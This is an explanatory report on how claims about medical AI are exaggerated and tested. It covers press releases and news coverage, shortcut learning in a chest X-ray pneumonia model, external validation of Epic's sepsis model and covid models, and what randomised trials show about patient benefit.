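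Newspapers mostly followed the press releases. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the resulting stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. Journalists added some exaggeration of their own, but much of what reached the public was already in the universities' releases.

The team later repeated the study with 534 press releases from eight journals, including *The Lancet* and *Nature*, in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016). Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, then tried to replicate the original result with university releases from 2014 and 2015. The results for causal claims were similar each time:

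| Source of the press releases | Releases with exaggerated causal claims | Stories exaggerated after an exaggerated release | Stories exaggerated after other releases | Exaggerated releases that got coverage | Other releases that got coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% | 57% | 50% |
| Journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% | 26% | 66% | 49% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% | 57% | 56% |

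In the replication, the link between releases and news also held for animal studies, but not for advice. Exaggerated advice appeared in 49% of news stories when the release contained it, compared with 60% when it didn't. Bratton and colleagues think this result reflects a flaw in the measure. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a press officer adds a warning not to eat too much of it, the warning is coded as exaggerated advice.

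None of the three studies found clear evidence that exaggerated press releases get more news coverage, which is the most surprising of their results. But exaggerated releases did slightly better in every comparison in the table, and the samples were too small to rule out a real advantage. In the two 2011 samples combined, 60% of releases with exaggerated causal claims got coverage, compared with 49% of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in thirteen. Releases with exaggerated advice did slightly worse than the others, at 49% against 52%. Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study that did find an advantage, with exaggerated releases about 1.5 times as likely to reach the news. If exaggeration does increase coverage, the effect is probably small.

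Sumner and colleagues combined their university and journal samples and found no sign that a caveat in a press release reduced news coverage. Stories were also far more likely to contain a caveat if the release did, but only about one release in seven had one. The coverage comparison for advice rests on 29 releases with a caveat, 14 of which got coverage.

All of these studies are observational, so they can't prove that the wording of a release causes the wording of the news. Press officers and journalists may independently exaggerate the same findings. The studies also use the journal article as their baseline, so they miss any exaggeration in the article itself. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020), Bratton and colleagues estimated that 40% of 168 articles based on correlations already made causal claims.

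The same paper also reports an improvement among press releases about journal articles that had not overstated causes. The share of these releases that overstated them fell from 28% in early 2014 to 13% in early 2015, just after the first study had attracted wide attention. Bratton and colleagues say this could be a natural fluctuation, since the rate in 2011 was 19%. Even if it was, press officers can write releases for months without overstating causes very often.

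It's unclear how far these findings apply to medical AI. A press release about a diagnostic program seldom presents a correlation as a cause. It is more likely to describe a test on stored scans as if it had taken place in a clinic, or to omit that the doctors in the comparison saw only the image and not the patient. Researchers would need a different coding system to count those errors. Claims may still reach the news in much the same way, because a reporter with an hour to write a story has little time to read the paper, whatever its subject.

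### How newspapers cover medical AI

Companies also supply much of the news about AI. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes a 2018 study of British news coverage of all kinds of AI. Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A company announcement may have no journal article behind it, which leaves reporters with nothing to check the claim against.

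Health coverage from the same period was overwhelmingly favourable. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* (Samuel, Diedericks and Derrick, 2020) analysed 90 British and Canadian newspaper articles from July 2018 to July 2019 and coded 78 as positive, eight as balanced and four as negative. In 50 of the articles, journalists described what AI does or will do without qualifiers such as "could" or "possibly".

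In this study, a "positive" article was one that described benefits and mentioned problems briefly or not at all. An accurate article about a good system could fit that description, so the individual cases are more informative. The *Daily Mail* reported that "Hi-tech computers detect dementia years in advance", and several other papers covered the same system. Most of the articles said little or nothing about the small sample or the preliminary nature of the findings, and any mention came at the end. Another headline announced a "cancer treatment revolution", although the article mentioned much further down that the system was not yet available to doctors.

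Samuel and colleagues also interviewed 18 researchers who used AI in health research. Sixteen saw it as just another tool for analysing data. Most complained of hype, and some blamed other scientists, who they thought used the label "AI" to attract money. One had tried to show doctors how uncertain a program's results were, and was asked, "why would you show me something you're not sure about?"

Bunz and Braghieri read the articles on AI and medicine in *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Daily Telegraph* and *The Guardian* between 2015 and October 2019. In 38% of them, the writer described AI as replacing or outperforming doctors, or wrote about it as if it were a person. The share was 49% in *The Wall Street Journal* and about 30% in the other two papers. Bunz and Braghieri suggest that business reporters more often write about speculative products, while other reporters cover systems that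 hospitals are already testing.

Bunz and Braghieri's study measures how journalists frame AI, not whether their stories are accurate. One example is a 2019 *Guardian* article headlined "AI equal with human experts in medical diagnosis, study finds", which reported the conclusion of a published review. Bunz and Braghieri object to the framing partly because it leaves readers little room to raise concerns. That may be a good objection, but it would apply to true stories as well as false ones.

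American news coverage of AI in radiology was also mostly positive, over a longer period. In *United States newspaper and online media coverage of artificial intelligence and radiology*, readers with expertise in radiology rated 379 articles from 1998 to 2023 and judged 74% positive towards AI and 9% negative. Benefits appeared in 76% of the articles and possible harms in 46%. Journalists interviewed or quoted a radiologist in fewer than a third, even though the articles were about radiology. Only one reader rated each article, so the percentages are approximate.

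Some recent coverage of AI has instead been negative. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a global study of headlines about AI in general, in which negative headlines outnumbered positive ones. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found alarmist headlines on 29 of 71 articles published between September 2025 and January 2026. All 71 were about people who had come to harm, so they can't show what typical coverage of medical AI is like.

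Researchers also overstate AI's failures. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which covers academic tests of AI in many fields, estimates that 52.5% of abstracts describe a finding about one model as a finding about "AI" as a whole. A paper in which one chatbot misdiagnoses patients can then lead to a headline that AI fails at diagnosis, even if the model was already out of date when the paper appeared.

### The forecast that radiologists would become obsolete

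In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer who has since won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". The Decoder recounts that he compared the profession to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

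Joshua Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that nobody on stage challenged this, although two other leading AI researchers sat beside Hinton. The argument seemed compelling at the time because deep learning had recently transformed image recognition, and a program can learn from far more scans than any person will see in a lifetime.

According to a trainee doctor writing in The New Republic eight years after Hinton's forecast, the late 2010s were full of articles about the end of radiology. The forecast changed as people repeated it, even when they were reporting that it had failed. Radiology Business, in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, gives Hinton's five years but omits that he said it "might be ten". AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* says he predicted that AI would do everything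 radiologists can do. In *Fortune*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) includes both numbers but turns "might be ten" into ten at most, and writes that Hinton expected AI to "kill the radiology profession". Hinton's claim was strong, but he had said only that deep learning would "do better than radiologists", without saying at what.

In May 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together, with the AI making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

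Meanwhile, radiologists have done well. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employed 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. The clinic is rich and famous and may not be typical, but *The New Republic* also described the largest shortage of radiologists in history, with some centres months behind on scans. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over the next 30 years.

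These figures show that the advice was bad, but not whether software reads scans better than people do. Radiologists also carry out procedures and talk to other doctors about what a scan means for the patient. If software makes each scan quicker to read, hospitals may order more scans and need just as many radiologists. A program could therefore beat radiologists at reading images while the profession kept growing. To find out whether one does, researchers have to compare its readings with those of radiologists.

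The ten years are now up. One commenter in an online thread, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, took the forecast to mean that deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely by November 2026, apart from any legal requirement for a trained doctor. The forecast failed by that standard. Hinton later interpreted it as covering only image analysis, and whether that narrower version came true depends on the type of scan and the program. His revised claim that he was right about the direction will be much harder to prove wrong because it has no date.

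The forecast was wrong and also overstated, because the evidence from image recognition in 2016 did not justify the words "completely obvious". William Schwartz was more cautious in his 1970 forecast, writing "probably".

Hinton's certainty mattered because he also advised people to stop training radiologists. The trainee who wrote in *The New Republic* was in the third year of college when Hinton spoke, and eight years later was only in the second year of specialist training. Medical schools and hospitals that stopped training radiologists in 2016 would have had fewer new ones well into the 2020s, and couldn't have reversed this quickly. If they had ignored the advice and Hinton had been right, some doctors would have had to retrain. The trainee knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

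## External validation: do accuracy figures hold up in other hospitals?

Even without data leakage or misleading reporting, an accuracy figure can overstate how well a model will work at another hospital. When a team tests a model on held-back patients from its own hospital, those patients resemble the ones in the training data. They have similar illnesses, and the same staff scanned them on the same machines. Another hospital may have older or sicker patients, different scanners and different ways of keeping records.

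Record-keeping matters because a model learns from the labels in a hospital's records. Suppose one hospital records pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentions it as a possibility, and another only when the radiologist is fairly sure. A model trained at the first hospital will flag some cases that the second doesn't record as pneumonia, and these will count as mistakes even though the model is applying the definition it learned. A larger share of its alarms will also be false at hospitals where the disease is rarer.

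External validation tests a finished model on different patients, such as those at another hospital. It is easily confused with two other checks. In a *reproduction*, researchers rerun the original code on the original data to see whether they get the same numbers. In a *replication*, they ask the same question in a new study, perhaps by building a similar model from other patients' data. A model can pass repeated reproductions and still fail at another hospital, because rerunning the code on the same unrepresentative data gives the same result each time.

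### A model that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two places, but 0.815 on patients from a hospital network in Indiana.

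The first figure, for the combined patients, is odd because it is higher than the same model's AUC on either group alone (0.805 for the Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 for the NIH patients).

This happened because 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of the NIH's, so the hospital an X-ray came from was a good guide to whether it showed pneumonia. When Zech and colleagues ranked the X-rays by hospital alone, ignoring the images, the AUC was 0.861. The AUC is the share of random pairs, one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, that are ranked correctly, where ties count as half. The published figures imply that in about 74% of these pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so ranking by hospital gets them all right. In another 25% or so, both X-rays came from the same hospital and are tied, which brings the total to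 about 86%.

Researchers call this kind of clue a *shortcut*, meaning something that goes along with the disease in the training data but isn't a sign of it. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the image to show left and right. Covering the marker would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

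To vary the shortcut, they then drew 10,000 patients from each hospital, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and changed only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
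| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model with the worst result at the hospitals it was trained on had the best result in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two columns for any of the four unbalanced versions. The evidence is weakest for the version with 1% at Mount Sinai and 9% at the NIH, where chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 37.

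Training on a single hospital's data doesn't remove the danger. Models trained at one hospital did significantly worse at the other, with the AUC falling from 0.802 to 0.717 for one hospital's model and from 0.750 to 0.695 for the other's. Mount Sinai's own data also contained shortcuts. Its wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. A network could distinguish their images every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). Zech and colleagues noticed the reversed images only when they looked through the X-rays by hand.

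The covid-19 pandemic produced an extreme version of the problem. If a team takes all its covid X-rays from one collection and all its other X-rays from another, a model can get every answer right by recognising the collection, without using any information about the lungs. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) used techniques that show which features of an image a model relies on. It found that recent covid models relied on confounding features of this kind rather than on signs of disease, and that models which seemed accurate failed in new hospitals.

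DeGrave and colleagues also warn that an external test can miss a shortcut, because the second hospital may have the same one. Zech and colleagues describe how this could happen with a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray, so a model may learn to detect the tube. This would work in almost any hospital where patients have already been treated, but would fail for a new patient in the emergency department who has no tube yet and still needs the diagnosis.

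### How often accuracy falls, and by how much

For years, few teams tested their algorithms on external data. AuntMinnie's *Most radiology AI studies lack proper validation* describes a South Korean review in which only 6% of radiology AI studies had done so. A 2019 review led by Xiaoxuan Liu also found that such tests were rare in imaging studies.

Accuracy usually fell when teams tested algorithms on external data. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) examined 86 externally validated algorithms. More than 80% did worse on the external data, and 24% did substantially worse, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* If the algorithms had been equally accurate everywhere, about half would have scored lower by chance, so 80% points to a real loss of accuracy.

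The typical loss in performance seems modest. *Radiology artificial intelligence* reviewed 535 deep learning studies from 2015 to 2019, 77 of which allowed a direct comparison of internal and external results. Performance fell by 6% on average, but results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% fall, so a hospital can't tell from the average how a model it is considering buying will perform.

White and colleagues think that selective analysis probably explains part of the fall in accuracy. If a team tests ten versions of a model and publishes only the one with the luckiest score, the next test will probably give a lower score, even at the same hospital. The drop looks like a failure to generalise, although the published score was too high even for the hospital where the model was first tested.

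Newer reviews cover narrower topics and find smaller drops in accuracy. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* found a combined sensitivity of 89% in internal tests and 83% in external ones, with specificity about the same in both. In *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a 2026 review of programs that detect macular degeneration (an eye disease) from photographs, sensitivity was 91% in the nine studies with external validation and 90% in the five without. Both reviews compare different models in different studies, so they can't show how much accuracy any one model lost when it was tested elsewhere. Teams confident enough to test externally may also have had better models to begin with.

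External tests seem to be getting more common, at least in some fields. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, another 2026 review, found external validation in 8 of its 13 studies of three-dimensional breast X-rays.

### Covid-19: hundreds of models, few of them usable

In early 2020 hospitals badly needed help deciding who had covid and who was likely to die of it, and research teams quickly produced models. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) first published their review of these models, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, that April and updated it as new models appeared.

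An early version of Wynants and colleagues' review covered 145 COVID-19 prediction models. *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records* quotes the review's description of the 50 that predicted how ill patients would become: "poorly reported, highly biased, and overly optimistic". One of them predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.90, based on 27 patients. A later version of the review covered 606 models, of which Wynants and colleagues judged seven potentially useful in practice, a figure that White and colleagues cite.

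The reviewers judged how the teams had built and checked their models, so seven out of 606, or about 1%, doesn't mean that the other 599 were tested and failed. A badly designed study can produce a decent model by accident, and most of these models never got the kind of test that would show whether they were any good. When another group set out to run such tests on models that predicted deaths, it found that every candidate in the July 2020 version of the review had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* explains that the group excluded only those with certain kinds of flaw, since a stricter rule would have left it with nothing to test.

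Models that read scans did no better. A 2021 review led by Michael Roberts found none fit for routine clinical use, although some had very high reported accuracy. *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients* summarises the reasons, including too little validation and datasets that were too small or too mixed.

The pandemic was an unusually hard test of medical AI because data were scarce and researchers were under great pressure to publish, so the 1% figure is probably a poor guide to the field in calmer times. But hospitals were also under pressure to use whatever was available, and a published AUC of 0.90 gave them little help in finding the seven.

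### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. More than half of American hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which released a model in 2018 that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic developed the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had published a test of it.

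In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, based on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Sepsis occurred in 843 of those, so there were about seven false alarms for each true one. The model missed the other 1,709 stays with sepsis (67%).

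In the study, the Epic Sepsis Model identified 183 patients who did not get antibiotics in time, which was 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis, including those whom doctors treated promptly. This figure is widely repeated and easy to misread. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, writes that the model identified only 7% of the septic patients whom clinicians had missed, but the share of missed patients it identified must have been higher.

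Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the hospital itself used that threshold, which was within the range Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. It also couldn't have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The complaint about tuning is harder to dismiss, and Epic's later decisions suggest that the company took it seriously.

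Epic also said that in real use the model would probably have identified those 183 patients, who might otherwise have been missed. This is Epic's best point, since a model that only finds patients whom doctors are already treating is useless. But those 183 patients amount to only one for every 38 alerts.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains why Epic's figure was so much higher. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh thought Epic had answered a question that mattered less to patients, though he didn't think its analysis was wrong.

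A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), shows how much the timing matters. It examined 77,582 hospital stays and evaluated the model three times, each time counting its scores up to a different moment.

| Scores counted | AUC | Share of septic patients flagged | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
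| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign that doctors were treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model used antibiotics as one of its predictors, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted. When Kamran and colleagues removed scores from after doctors had acted, the model did no better than chance. This test is slightly too strict, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model less data.

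On the generous count in the first row, the model did at least as well in Michigan as Epic had reported, although the definitions differ. This suggests that the move to Michigan was not the model's main problem. Much of the apparent fall from 0.83 to 0.63 came from a difference in what was measured.

The Epic sepsis model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that it flagged 14.7% of septic patients in two county emergency departments in Texas, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

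### The revised version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022, using a more flexible method. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic began recommending training the algorithm on each hospital's own data before use. The company also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins.

The new version of Epic's sepsis model is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 visits at four American health systems that had each tuned the model to their own records. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Epic's own figures for the new version were 0.83 to 0.86, and this time independent researchers roughly confirmed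 them. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only scores recorded before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of septic patients, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital that wanted warnings of sepsis within the next 12 hours would get 21 to 35 alerts for each case. The model also can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, which ruled out 30% of the septic patients at Michigan. The study did not examine whether the model saved lives.

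The highest AUCs call for some caution because they depend on which patients are in the sample. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy of the new version at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing doctors its scores. Its AUC was 0.89 across all 198,494 visits, using the sepsis definition it was trained on, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

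Both figures are correct. Two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. It's fairly easy to rank a septic patient above someone with a sprained ankle, so including these visits raises the AUC. Picking out the septic patients among those ill enough to be admitted is harder. In the study by Wong and colleagues, half the visits lasted about five hours or less at the two systems with the highest AUCs, which may explain part of their lead. For the same reason, the new version's 0.92 can't be compared directly with the old version's 0.63, which came from patients in hospital. The fair comparison tests both versions on the same patients, and there the new version did better everywhere.

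Measured accuracy also depended on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three standard definitions and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. That spread is larger than the drop in AUC for many models when they are used at another hospital.

### Google's retinopathy screening

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. Doctors look for it in photographs of the retina. In 2016, Google researchers published a deep learning program to detect it, based on stored photographs. Google later studied the system in clinics in Thailand.

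In a working clinic, some photographs come out too dark or blurred to read, a problem that stored photographs can hide. Suppose a program correctly grades 95% of the photographs it accepts but rejects one in five. Only 76% of patients then get a correct answer, while 4% get a wrong one and 20% need another photograph or a trip to a specialist. If someone has already removed the bad photographs from the test set, readers will see only the 95%.

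Google's system did better in later prospective testing than in its early use in Thailand, so the clinic study is not conclusive. Better cameras, lighting and routines can fix some of the problems that arise in a first clinic, without any change to the program.

A retinal program's accuracy can also vary between outside datasets, so a single external result settles little. Zech and colleagues cite a system from Daniel Ting's team that was tested on several outside datasets, with AUCs ranging from 0.889 to 0.983. A company with such a system could truthfully advertise either number as its external validation.

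### Does a fall refute the claim?

Whether a drop in accuracy at another hospital undermines the original result depends on the claim and on why the accuracy fell. If a model does worse in Indiana because the patients there are harder to diagnose, the result still stands for the original hospital, and the claim only needs narrowing. The problem is more serious if the model relied on a shortcut instead of signs of disease. The pneumonia model did have an AUC of 0.931 on the mixed X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, but the external test revealed that anyone who took this to mean it was good at detecting pneumonia had been wrong even about those two institutions.

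Epic's first model falls somewhere in between. At Michigan, patients with high scores were more likely to have sepsis, but the model failed as an early warning, which is what hospitals wanted it for.

Accuracy can also rise at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues point out that a model trained on messy labels may do better on clear examples chosen by a doctor. Interpreting an external result, good or bad, therefore requires knowing which patients were included.

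Retraining a model on local data, as Epic now recommends, addresses several of the causes at once because it fits the model to local patients, machines and record-keeping. The second version's results suggest that this can work. But all four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had tuned the model, so the study can't separate the effect of tuning from that of the better method.

Local training also means the company is selling a method that produces a different model at each hospital, so an AUC from Michigan measures only the model produced there. Score thresholds don't carry over either. To catch 60% of septic patients, Michigan had to set its threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss many cases without knowing it, unless it ran its own test.

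Many hospitals would struggle to do that. Fierce Healthcare quotes an editorial, published with the first Michigan study, saying that health systems must support data scientists who can evaluate such models. A small hospital may not have any, and may see too few cases for a model to learn from. Even a model trained on one hospital's records can pick up that hospital's shortcuts, like the reversed images in Mount Sinai's emergency department.

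A hospital's own test of a model can also go out of date. In April 2020, less than a month after its first covid patient arrived, the University of Michigan switched off Epic's sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. The model was the same one the hospital had used in March. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but that some of the extra alerts may have been right because many covid patients were extremely ill.

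## From accuracy to patient benefit: what randomised trials show

A program can detect a disease accurately at every hospital without helping patients. Patients benefit only if doctors act on what it finds and acting sooner improves the outcome.

Suppose a program finds 100 people whose disease doctors would otherwise have missed. In 30 of them, the disease would never have caused harm, so treatment can only make them worse off. Doctors call this *overdiagnosis*. Suppose also that doctors dismiss or overlook half of the program's findings, harmful and harmless alike. Then 35 people get treatment for a disease that would have hurt them, and 15 get treatment they don't need. Only seven of the 35 end up healthier, because for the rest treatment would have worked just as well a few months later or doesn't work at all. The company can truthfully announce 100 extra diagnoses, although only seven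 people benefited.

These numbers are invented. An accuracy study can't supply the real ones, because it stops at the 100 diagnoses.

### Alerts that change little

Randomised trials have found several programs that worked as designed but made little difference. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, describe a Danish program that recognised 85% of cardiac arrests from emergency calls. Dispatchers recognised 93.7% of cardiac arrests with its alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They often disregarded the alerts, and they already recognised most cardiac arrests unaided.

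An American system that searched for diagnoses missing from patients' records found 4.6 times as many as usual care did. Doctors accepted 22% of its alerts, and the quality of care did not measurably improve. Another program made a useful cut in the time doctors needed to review the records of children with asthma, from 11.3 minutes to 3.5, but the children had about as many asthma attacks as before.

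Ceccarelli and colleagues noticed that the decision-support programs with disappointing results tended to interrupt doctors with an alert or give them another risk score, while programs that were part of the normal routine did better. Faster results can also help. In one trial, patients with diabetes were more likely to follow up a referral when a program graded their eye photographs immediately than when they had to wait for a clinician to grade them.

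The largest recent disappointment is TRICORDER, a British trial of an AI stethoscope that listens for signs of heart disease. Researchers randomly assigned general practices, covering about 1.55 million patients, to receive the stethoscope or carry on as usual. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection* reports that the rate of new heart failure diagnoses after 12 months was 0.94 times as high in the practices with the stethoscope as in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the device produced no detectable increase in diagnoses.

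Imperial BRC, the research centre that supported the trial, announced in *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* that the device found heart conditions "faster and more frequently", then added that total heart failure diagnoses had not risen significantly. The first claim is based on cases where doctors used the stethoscope, rather than on all the practices that received it. Detection was higher in those cases, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences. But doctors are more likely to use the device when they already suspect heart disease, and statistical adjustment can't fully remove the effect of that suspicion.

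Health Tech World's *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds* (2026) attributes the trial's failure to show an overall benefit to doctors using the device inconsistently. This is plausible, since the practices recorded 12,725 examinations with it, enough for fewer than one in fifty of their patients, although most patients would not have needed one. But low use doesn't show that heavier use would have succeeded. As StatsChat (2026) points out, the device has to be "better than a stethoscope together with natural intelligence".

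### What the reviews of trials found

Randomised trials of medical AI used to be very rare. Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, searched for all those published up to October 2021 and found 41. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 published between 2018 and November 2023. A 2022 review led by Lam, which *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* summarises, covered 39. The newest reviews are by Ceccarelli and colleagues and by Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), whose *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* is limited to heart and circulatory disease.

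| Review | Trials | Trials with a favourable main result | Trials at a single site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam's review | 39 | 77% | 56–59% |
| Plana and colleagues | 41 | Not counted | 51% |
| Han and colleagues | 86 | 81% | 63% |
| Ceccarelli and colleagues | 54 | 74% | Not counted |
| Ong and colleagues | 31 | 71% | 42% |

Many of the same trials appear in more than one review, so the rows are not independent evidence. The 74% is also approximate, because the totals Ceccarelli and colleagues give for different kinds of AI don't quite add up to their overall total. They also considered the trial authors' own interpretation when classifying a result as positive, so spin may have affected some classifications.

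Most of the successful trials measured something other than patients' health. In 46 of the 86 trials that Han and colleagues reviewed, the main outcome was how well someone detected or measured something. Another 18 measured how care was managed (for example, how long patients' blood sugar stayed within the target range), 15 measured patients' behaviour or symptoms, and seven measured doctors' decisions. The trials of detection and measurement succeeded somewhat less often than the rest (76% against 88%), so a better chance of success doesn't seem to be why teams chose these outcomes.

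The word "clinical" can hide this distinction. Plana and colleagues classified the outcomes of 34 of the 41 trials they reviewed as clinical, but those 34 include trials that counted polyps. Ceccarelli and colleagues later summarised Han's review as finding that most trials improved "clinical outcomes", which a reader could take to mean that most trials made patients healthier.

AI also doesn't reliably save time. In the 52 trials in Han's review that measured time, AI made the work significantly faster in 18 and slower in 13. It saved time in all five radiology trials that measured it.

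Trials that did measure patients' health have produced some of the best evidence for medical AI. Only three of the 31 heart trials used what Ong and colleagues call a hard clinical endpoint as their main outcome, but all three found a benefit:

- In Taiwan, a program that read electrocardiograms alerted doctors to hospital patients at high risk of dying. Among 15,965 patients, the rate of death within 90 days was about 17% lower with the program.
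- In China, doctors at some hospitals used a program that helped them treat stroke patients. Among 21,603 patients, the rate of new strokes, heart attacks and deaths from vascular disease was about 26% lower.
- In a trial in five countries, doctors used AI to decide which heart tissue to destroy in patients with a persistent irregular heartbeat. The irregular heartbeat returned much less often than after the standard procedure.

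The Taiwanese result is the least certain, since its confidence interval runs from a 1% to a 30% reduction in deaths. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* that the effect was concentrated among patients the program rated as high-risk. That supports the result, because those are the patients an alert could help.

Taj and colleagues found only nine studies that compared care with and without such a program in general adult medicine. Four reported fewer deaths, but three of these were not randomised. The largest reduction in deaths among the trials that Ceccarelli and colleagues reviewed was 38%, in patients with pneumonia, but they judged that trial to be at high risk of bias.

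Randomised trials of large language models are even rarer. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 clinical studies of these models, of which 19 were prospective randomised trials with data from real patients.

### Is an 81% success rate believable?

Researchers usually make a trial large enough to have an 80% or 90% chance of detecting the benefit they hope for. They accept some risk of missing a real benefit because a larger trial costs more. So even if every AI tool worked exactly as hoped, we would expect about 10% to 20% of trials to miss the benefit.

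In Han's review, 81 trials set out to show an improvement and 65 of them (80%) did. If each trial had an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit, we would expect this result if every tool worked. If the chance were 90%, about nine in ten tools would have to work. Both scenarios seem unlikely in a young field where most trials had only a few hundred patients.

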